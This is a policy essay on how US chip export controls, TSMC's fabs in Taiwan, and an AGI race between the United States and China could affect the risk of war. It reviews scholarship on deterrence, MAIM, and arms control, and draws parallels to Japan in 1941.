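McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, published by the US Army War College, proposed making the loss of the plants certain if China invaded. They doubted that the United States could still deter an invasion by threatening to defeat it. They preferred deterrence by punishment, which means convincing China that it could take Taiwan but would regret it. The United States and Taiwan would plan to destroy TSMC's facilities, perhaps with an automatic mechanism so that Beijing could not hope they would change their minds. American and allied governments would prepare to evacuate TSMC's engineers. Taiwan could also threaten to fire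 missiles at chip plants in mainland China.

McKinney and Harris admitted that none of their proposed punishments would be enough on its own. They therefore added economic sanctions, preparations for guerrilla warfare and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might develop nuclear weapons. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese independence, which would make it easier for China to leave things as they were.

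The precedent they cite is Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. But Sweden was selling Germany the ore, and buying it was much easier than fighting for it. The precedent therefore supports threatening demolition while continuing to trade, which is different from threatening it while withholding the chips.

Japan's planners expected to find the oil wells in the Dutch East Indies damaged, allowed time for repairs and attacked anyway. This gives some reason to doubt that a threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants would deter China. The threat might be stronger in Taiwan's case because repairing a chip plant could take years, but it can deter only an attacker that wants the plants.

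The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes this objection and two others. The first is that talk of demolition helps Chinese propaganda, which could weaken Taiwanese people's will to fight. In 2023, Chinese propagandists accused the United States of a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". The second is that the threat is unnecessary, because the United States could disable the fabs by withdrawing machines and support. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's armed forces would need advanced chips for their missiles during a war, and recommends a chip embargo instead.

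A supply cutoff has advantages over explosives, since it would kill no workers and governments could reverse it if Taiwan survived. But unlike demolition, it depends on allied unity, which Collins and Erickson doubt.

American intentions are unclear. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, said in November 2022 that he did not think the United States would ever let China take the factories intact, according to the blog post *A Fearsome Prediction for Taiwan*. Taiwanese defence officials have denied a Bloomberg report that the White House had a contingency plan to destroy the factories, according to Lo's *Computer chips are the new oil*.

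### Does denial make war cheaper for China?

Chip denial could make war more likely even if China had no wish to seize the fabs. If China already cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, going to war would not cut off its access to them. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this argument three weeks after the October 2022 controls. He wrote that China had had a good reason to keep TSMC safe, but asked "what use is TSMC to China?" if it could no longer get the chips.

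The size of this effect depends on how much else China would lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a war China would lose 4 units of value from advanced AI chips, 16 from other Taiwanese chips and 80 from other trade. Its leaders attack if the value they place on taking Taiwan, minus military losses, is greater than the total. Without chip controls, that threshold is 100. If controls have already taken away the AI chips, it is 96, so the controls change the decision only for leaders who put the value between 96 and 100. If China also learned to make the other chips itself, the threshold would fall to 80, which would be much more dangerous.

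In this example, denying China chips does reduce what it would lose by going to war, but only slightly, because the controls cover only a small part of that loss. Thompson himself still doubted in 2022 that there would be a war, because the American and Chinese economies remained so closely tied. Turton expects China to act irrationally, but his column gives another reason for doubt. China and Taiwan both import large amounts of food and energy, so after a conquest China would have to supply both while American and allied submarines attacked its shipping.

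The argument is more worrying over the long term. Pham and Scholten say that controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, which weakens their hold over it. China was already trying to do this. Its 2015 industrial plan called for Chinese firms to make 40% of the chips used in China by 2020 and 70% by 2025, although they made only about 6% in 2020. The controls probably sped up this effort, because they gave companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, which had preferred foreign chips, a strong reason to work with Chinese manufacturers.

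The November 2026 rule extends the same problem to rented compute. In a war, Chinese companies would probably lose access to the foreign data centres where they rent Nvidia chips. If the United States takes most of that access away first, Beijing has less to lose by fighting.

Thompson proposes selling China chips but not the machines to make them. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, he argued for letting Nvidia sell to China and letting Huawei buy directly from TSMC. Pham and Scholten would instead limit the controls to technologies with direct military uses and state the conditions for lifting them. Under either approach, the United States cannot make China dependent on Taiwanese chips again unless Beijing accepts them, and Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved.

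American dependence on TSMC has grown. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Thompson observed in February 2025 that China was learning to manage with SMIC's chips, while the American AI industry relied completely on TSMC. This gives the United States more reason to defend Taiwan, which should make Beijing more cautious, but it also gives China a way to hurt the United States. Thompson warned in January 2026 that if only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles alone. China would then be attacking American AI rather than seizing chips. Japan's plans for the Indies included nothing similar, because Japan needed the oil wells to work.

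### Why Beijing wants Taiwan

According to a record quoted by McKinney and Harris, Mao Zedong told US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in October 1975 that China might recover Taiwan in a hundred years, but that he would not want it then because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. TSMC was founded twelve years later, in 1987. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Beijing would be just as determined to control Taiwan if the island were poor and agrarian.

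McKinney and Harris attribute China's desire for Taiwan to nationalism, the belief that Taiwan is lost Chinese territory and the Communist Party's need for legitimacy at home. Control of Taiwan would also strengthen China's position in East Asia. They think Beijing has become less patient because Taiwanese people increasingly see themselves as a separate nation and because it suspects the United States of encouraging them. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for the use of force under conditions unrelated to chips, namely if Taiwan moves towards independence or if peaceful unification becomes impossible.

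Chips may still affect the timing or the method of an attack. But Beijing is spending heavily on its own chip industry and recruiting Taiwanese engineers, which McCallion takes as a sign that it does not plan to get chips by conquest soon. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a government could do both and still secretly plan to seize the fabs. In 2024 Xi listed Taiwan and China's right to development as separate red lines, which suggests he sees them as distinct disputes, though a crisis could make them harder to separate.

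Japan wanted the Dutch East Indies largely for their oil. China's large Daqing oilfield lies in Manchuria, which Japan already controlled in the 1930s. Japan would have had much less reason to invade the Indies if its geologists had found the field then and managed to develop it. China would still claim Taiwan even if it could make every chip it needed, and it might be more willing to fight for the island.

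### Military odds and new fabs

McKinney and Harris (2024) point out in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* that for decades China could not have conquered Taiwan quickly. By 2021 they thought it probably could, even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that the Chinese military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. McCallion wrote in 2022 that the United States tended to lose war games over Taiwan, citing comments from 2019 and 2020. By February 2025 Thompson thought the balance between China and Taiwan alone decidedly favoured China.

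These judgements are too old to show how a war would go in late 2026, and McKinney, Harris and McCallion all use theirs to argue against relying on American force. The judgements still suggest that Beijing may have grown more confident for reasons unrelated to chips. McCallion also warns that a visible American build-up could persuade Beijing to attack before its chances get worse. The reinforcement of the Philippines had a similar effect on Japan in 1941.

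Chipmakers are building plants outside Taiwan, but slowly. TSMC spent $41 billion on new plants and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a plant takes two to three years to build and that the 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but in January 2026 it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery. A war that closed the Taiwanese plants would therefore have interrupted the supply of American-made chips too.

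Pham and Scholten worry that if the United States makes enough chips at home, it will be less willing to defend Taiwan. They support building TSMC fabs in Arizona but oppose moving the whole supply chain to the United States. McCallion welcomes new fabs because they would leave the United States less exposed to a war that he thinks it should not fight. American reliance on Taiwan's chips is likely to fall only slightly before 2028. Until then, China could probably do more harm to the American AI industry by closing Taiwan's plants than it could later, but it would not gain a working chip supply.

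## Would a state attack to stop a rival's advanced AI?

A state that feared a rival's advanced AI could attack the rival's AI projects instead of Taiwan. It might sabotage their software, bomb their data centres or kill their researchers. It would aim to stop the rival from building a lead that nobody could close afterwards. The attack would gain it no territory or chips.

### Four things leaders would weigh

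Burdette and Demelash judged such a war unlikely after considering four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the ways of preventing it would work, how much the state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes them from the version that RAND later published (Clark 2025).

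The expected shift in power is most dangerous when it is large, fast and lasting. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the country that gets it first to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Clark writes that the danger would be greater if AI systems could improve themselves and change the military balance very quickly.

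*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives reasons to expect a slower shift. A country with AGI would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which would sometimes prove unworkable. Experts are divided. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks.

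Whether an attack would work depends on how concentrated the rival's project is. If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, destroying them could delay the rival for a long time. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares. Data centres are vulnerable, as Iran showed when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But even after an attack, the rival would still have its surviving engineers, its research and any copies of its models stored elsewhere.

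The cost of an attack could be anything from a diplomatic protest over a hacking operation to nuclear war.

Most countries would never consider an attack because they do not see conflict as inevitable. France, like China, would fall far behind if only the United States had AGI, but French leaders do not expect an American invasion. Chinese leaders might, or they might expect a stronger United States to make demands they could not refuse. Burdette and Demelash count both as conflict. An American promise of restraint would not help much if nothing could hold the United States to it later, which is the commitment problem Japan faced in 1941.

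The four variables can go into one rough formula. A leader attacks if:

b × h × e × L > w × N + C

b is the chance that the rival will gain a lasting lead, h is the chance that it would use the lead to do harm, and e is the chance that an attack would prevent this. L is the size of that harm. On the other side, w is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, N is the damage from such a war, and C is all other losses from the attack. In the table, L is 100 and N is 1,000. All the numbers are invented.

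| Leader and method | b | h | e | Gain | w | C | Total cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, missile strike | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2% | 5 | 25 | No |
| Convinced, missile strike | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21.6 | 2% | 5 | 25 | No |
| Convinced, more effective strike | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43.2 | 2% | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Convinced, more effective strike, higher nuclear risk | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43.2 | 5% | 5 | 55 | No |
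| Sceptical, covert sabotage | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.2% | 1 | 3 | No |
| Convinced, covert sabotage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 10.8 | 0.2% | 1 | 3 | Yes |

The sceptical leader never attacks, which fits Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI matter more than the technology's real state. The convinced leader bombs data centres only if the strike is likely to work and the nuclear risk is low, but will try sabotage even if it usually fails. War could therefore be unlikely even when sabotage is likely. The formula leaves out other options, such as developing one's own AI faster or stealing the rival's models, which would make an attack less attractive.

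### Attacking to keep a monopoly

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, keeps their finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is probably because a country with AGI would know better than its rivals what the technology could do. It might also be better able to attack, especially in cyberspace.

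The history of nuclear weapons gives this finding limited support. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although some Americans proposed doing so. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites and decided against an unprovoked strike. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons or could do Israel much damage in return, whereas China and the United States both have large nuclear arsenals.

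### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI), argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In its account, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will disable the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state will make the bid. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argues that sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

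IAPS breaks the MAIM argument into three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The second is that China will therefore sabotage the American project. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war. MAIM stops an American project only if all three are true. If the first two are true and the third is false, the same reasoning implies a war.

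Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Their most damaging objection is about credibility, because they think neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that the threat would slow anyone down, because a state might hope to reach superintelligence before its rival acted.

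A defender of MAIM could answer that a saboteur doesn't have to hit hundreds of targets. Corrupting one long training run might delay the rival by months, and hackers could do it again. This argument holds only while progress depends on a few large projects. MAIM would also then offer only repeated delays, which would not reassure a government that expected to lose everything once the rival succeeded. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

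MAIM also conflicts with the advice to disperse and harden data centres. Under MAIM, each side stays calm because it knows it can stop the other, so a country that protects its data centres too well becomes more threatening. Burdette and Demelash argue instead that protection makes attacks less tempting. Vulnerable data centres might discourage a country from seeking dominance, but they would also make it easier to attack a country that was not seeking it.

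*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends tight controls on AI chips. Governments would track them as they track the material for nuclear bombs, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups. Controls limited to that purpose are compatible with MAIM, and China might support them. Broadly denying chips to China is harder to reconcile with MAIM, because Chinese leaders are supposed to tolerate American progress only as long as the United States makes no bid for dominance, and they could see the denial as part of such a bid.

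### Is the race self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. These assumptions are usually used to argue for racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make a race extremely dangerous, because a rival that shared them would have a strong reason to attack before it lost the race. A race would also raise the risk that people lose control of the AI, and the winning government might use its power against its own citizens.

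They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from the less hopeful prisoner's dilemma, but in its model shared knowledge of the risks can make coordination possible. The payoffs below are invented and are for one of the two countries.

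| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, in either dilemma | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, a country in the trust dilemma holds back when:

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), so p > 2/3

Each side therefore has to be fairly confident that the other will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The models differ in whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint, which depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control of its own AI.

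Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that it would lead to an attack. They doubt that governments understand what is at stake. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would become especially likely if it were evident that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

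The war they fear could also start by accident. Governments in a race might hand more military decisions to AI and leave themselves less time to think in a crisis. Because cyberattacks can be hidden, a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. They expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Their main worry is that a race would push governments to neglect safety until nobody could control the result. They quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. That danger gives other countries a second motive to attack. A government that completely trusted its rival's intentions might still fear that the rival was about to build something that would endanger everyone. No comparable fear existed in 1941, because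 oil deliveries to American ports posed no danger to Japan.

### Nuclear weapons and unclear progress

Nuclear weapons make an attack more dangerous for the attacker and reduce the harm from coming second in the race for advanced AI. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI could not give a state a reliable first strike against a nuclear-armed rival or a perfect defence. The attacker would have to plan an enormously complex operation without ever testing it in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver bombs. Even a country that AGI had made far richer could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

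Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who worry that advanced AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that stops every missile. Nobody can rule this out, because the technology does not yet exist. Fearon's argument is stronger for the first years after AGI, when a state would still have to build and deploy whatever its AI had designed. China's rapid nuclear build-up, which CNAS has studied separately, also gives an attacker more weapons to find.

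Fearon's argument would reassure only leaders who believed it. In the same volume, Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues point out that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over a threatened change in its position.

Nuclear weapons are also much better at deterring invasion than at deterring sabotage, which looked like the most tempting method in the table and is the one they do least to prevent. A threat to start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run would not be believable, and the victim might not know who was responsible. Mueller similarly argues that deterrence by retaliation works poorly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations that the attacker can deny.

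Uncertainty about AI progress has mixed effects, but it makes a deliberate, planned war less likely. Japan's planners could measure their oil in barrels and compare their fleet with the American one in tons, but AI progress has no comparable unit. CNAS points out that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor visible from outside. Without a clear threshold, leaders considering an attack can usually wait for better information.

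But states that are unsure of a rival's AI abilities may also imagine the worst. Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, because states will misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, since everyone would learn sooner what the technology can do. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors already cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's solution also depends on openness, which is unlikely in a race between governments that fear each other. In a crisis, with forces on alert and little time, ambiguity would probably do more to cause a war than to delay one.

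### What the two governments seem to believe

American leaders often talk as if AI will be decisive. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.), and his administration says it wants global dominance in AI. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first.

American policy has been less consistent. A government convinced that the next few years of AI would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to approve the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to its main rival. Rendall and colleagues likewise take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not fully committed to a race. Nvidia's lobbying and the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips could also explain the loosening. The November 2026 rule on rented compute, however, suggests a stronger commitment to the race.

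AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, according to CNAS, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. CNAS considers four views of China's approach and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of them. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and companies connected with the United States, some of whom profit from it.

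Beijing's decision to keep out most H200 chips is better evidence of its thinking than its speeches are, because the decision hurt Chinese companies. Leaders who thought the AI race would end within two or three years would probably have let the chips in, so Beijing acted as if it had time. It may have misjudged how much time it has, and it may have a secret programme with better access to chips. But nothing it has done in public suggests that it expects to lose everything soon, as Japan's leaders did in late 1941.

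These beliefs could change quickly. American officials have spent several years saying that AI will decide the balance of power, and each new model makes the claim easier to believe. If Chinese leaders come to believe it, they will see the chip controls differently. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become helps leaders prepare, but it may also make them more willing to attack.

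### How chip denial changes the danger

Denying chips to the country that is behind delays the second AGI, not the first. In the illustration below, which again uses invented numbers, AGI takes 100 units of compute. The leader starts with 10 units and doubles its stock every year. The follower starts with 2. The table shows the years between the leader's AGI and the follower's.

| | Follower doubles its compute every year | Denial limits the follower's growth to 50% a year |
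|---|---|---|
| AGI always takes 100 units | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Better methods halve the requirement every year | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The leader arrives after 3.3 years in the first row and 1.7 in the second, with or without denial. Denial delays the follower by four years if methods don't improve, but by only about eight months if they improve quickly. The real effect is probably somewhere in between. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let many countries build superintelligence with ordinary hardware.

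A wider gap could increase China's fear. A year or two might not matter if the United States needed that long to turn AGI into weapons and economic growth, but six years would give it much more time. In the formula above, this means a higher b. Chip denial may also raise h, because a country that tries to hold back a rival's whole industry looks more likely to abuse a lead. Sullivan did not threaten to attack anyone when he called for the largest possible lead in 2022, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder how the United States planned to use it.

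The main argument that denial makes the world safer is that a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack in the meantime and Washington would use the lead for safety, which they see little sign that the Trump administration would do. The second objection is more serious, because American companies also compete with each other and nothing obliges them to use the time gained for safety work.

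Denying China AI chips could also make it less able to attack, or less hopeful that an attack would gain it anything. If China were far behind in AI, it might have weaker cyber weapons, and it might conclude that its only realistic plan was to copy American AGI later. But it could still slow American AI by attacking TSMC's plants.

The risk of an American attack depends on whether denying China chips works. If China falls well behind, the United States has no reason to attack its AI projects. If China catches up anyway, through smuggling, better methods or its own chips, American leaders who have described the lead as vital will have to accept losing it or find another way to keep it. In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that officials use a simulation to work out when and how they would block a Chinese AGI project. He thinks the government should consider measures as extreme as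 strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished it.

By then the United States would have fewer peaceful options. While China still buys American chips or rents them abroad, Washington can threaten to cut off the supply if a Chinese project becomes alarming. Once it has done so, it can only tighten enforcement, offer to sell again or use force. Roosevelt gave up the same kind of leverage when the oil stopped in 1941. The parallel is imperfect because Washington could still press its allies to withhold chipmaking machines, which would do China more lasting harm than another ban on chips.

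The Burdette and Demelash finding about monopolies is a problem for supporters of denial, because it suggests that the danger may be greatest after the United States has built advanced AI. Denial would prolong that dangerous period by keeping China from catching up. The pressure at any one moment would be lower, though, because a China six years behind is less alarming than a China six months behind. The worst policy might be one that greatly frightens Beijing but gives Washington only a short lead, as in the bottom row of the table.

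### Ways to reassure a rival

Mueller uses deterrence theory to group the ways to prevent an attack on AGI projects into three categories: making an attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. Ways to make peace more attractive include openness about what a project is doing and agreements to share technology. The United States could also offer China a steady supply of chips in return for inspections or limits on the largest training runs. CNAS, by contrast, wants to keep American technology out of China's AI development altogether, though it also wants talks with China about AGI. The United States could do both, but its negotiators would have little to offer unless they could at least discuss easing the controls.

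RAND researchers have also suggested steps that the United States could take alone. Mazarr recommends restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that the country could survive even if it was not first. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. It would directly reduce the fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead. China could do the same, although that would also make its AI harder for the United States to stop.

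Formal arms control would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by using separate hardware or watermarks. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They think AI can greatly amplify a state's power, which is also why others want to limit it.

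Rendall and colleagues compare ideas for an international AI monopoly with the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. Those plans failed, and Rendall and colleagues expect similar obstacles now. They have more hope for joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if wider agreements did not. Whoever reached superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. Joint research would do less to reassure a government that feared its rival's intentions, because the rival could still use an AI it fully controlled against that government.

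When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS judged that this improved the prospects for AI diplomacy. The channel could help most with the risk of accidents, because a government that discovered an intrusion in its AI systems could ask about it before retaliating. Each side could also learn whether the other really expects AI to be decisive. But the channel cannot make either side's promises binding. If American officials want to convince Beijing that they are not seeking a permanent lead, Chinese officials will probably ask them to explain the chip controls first.
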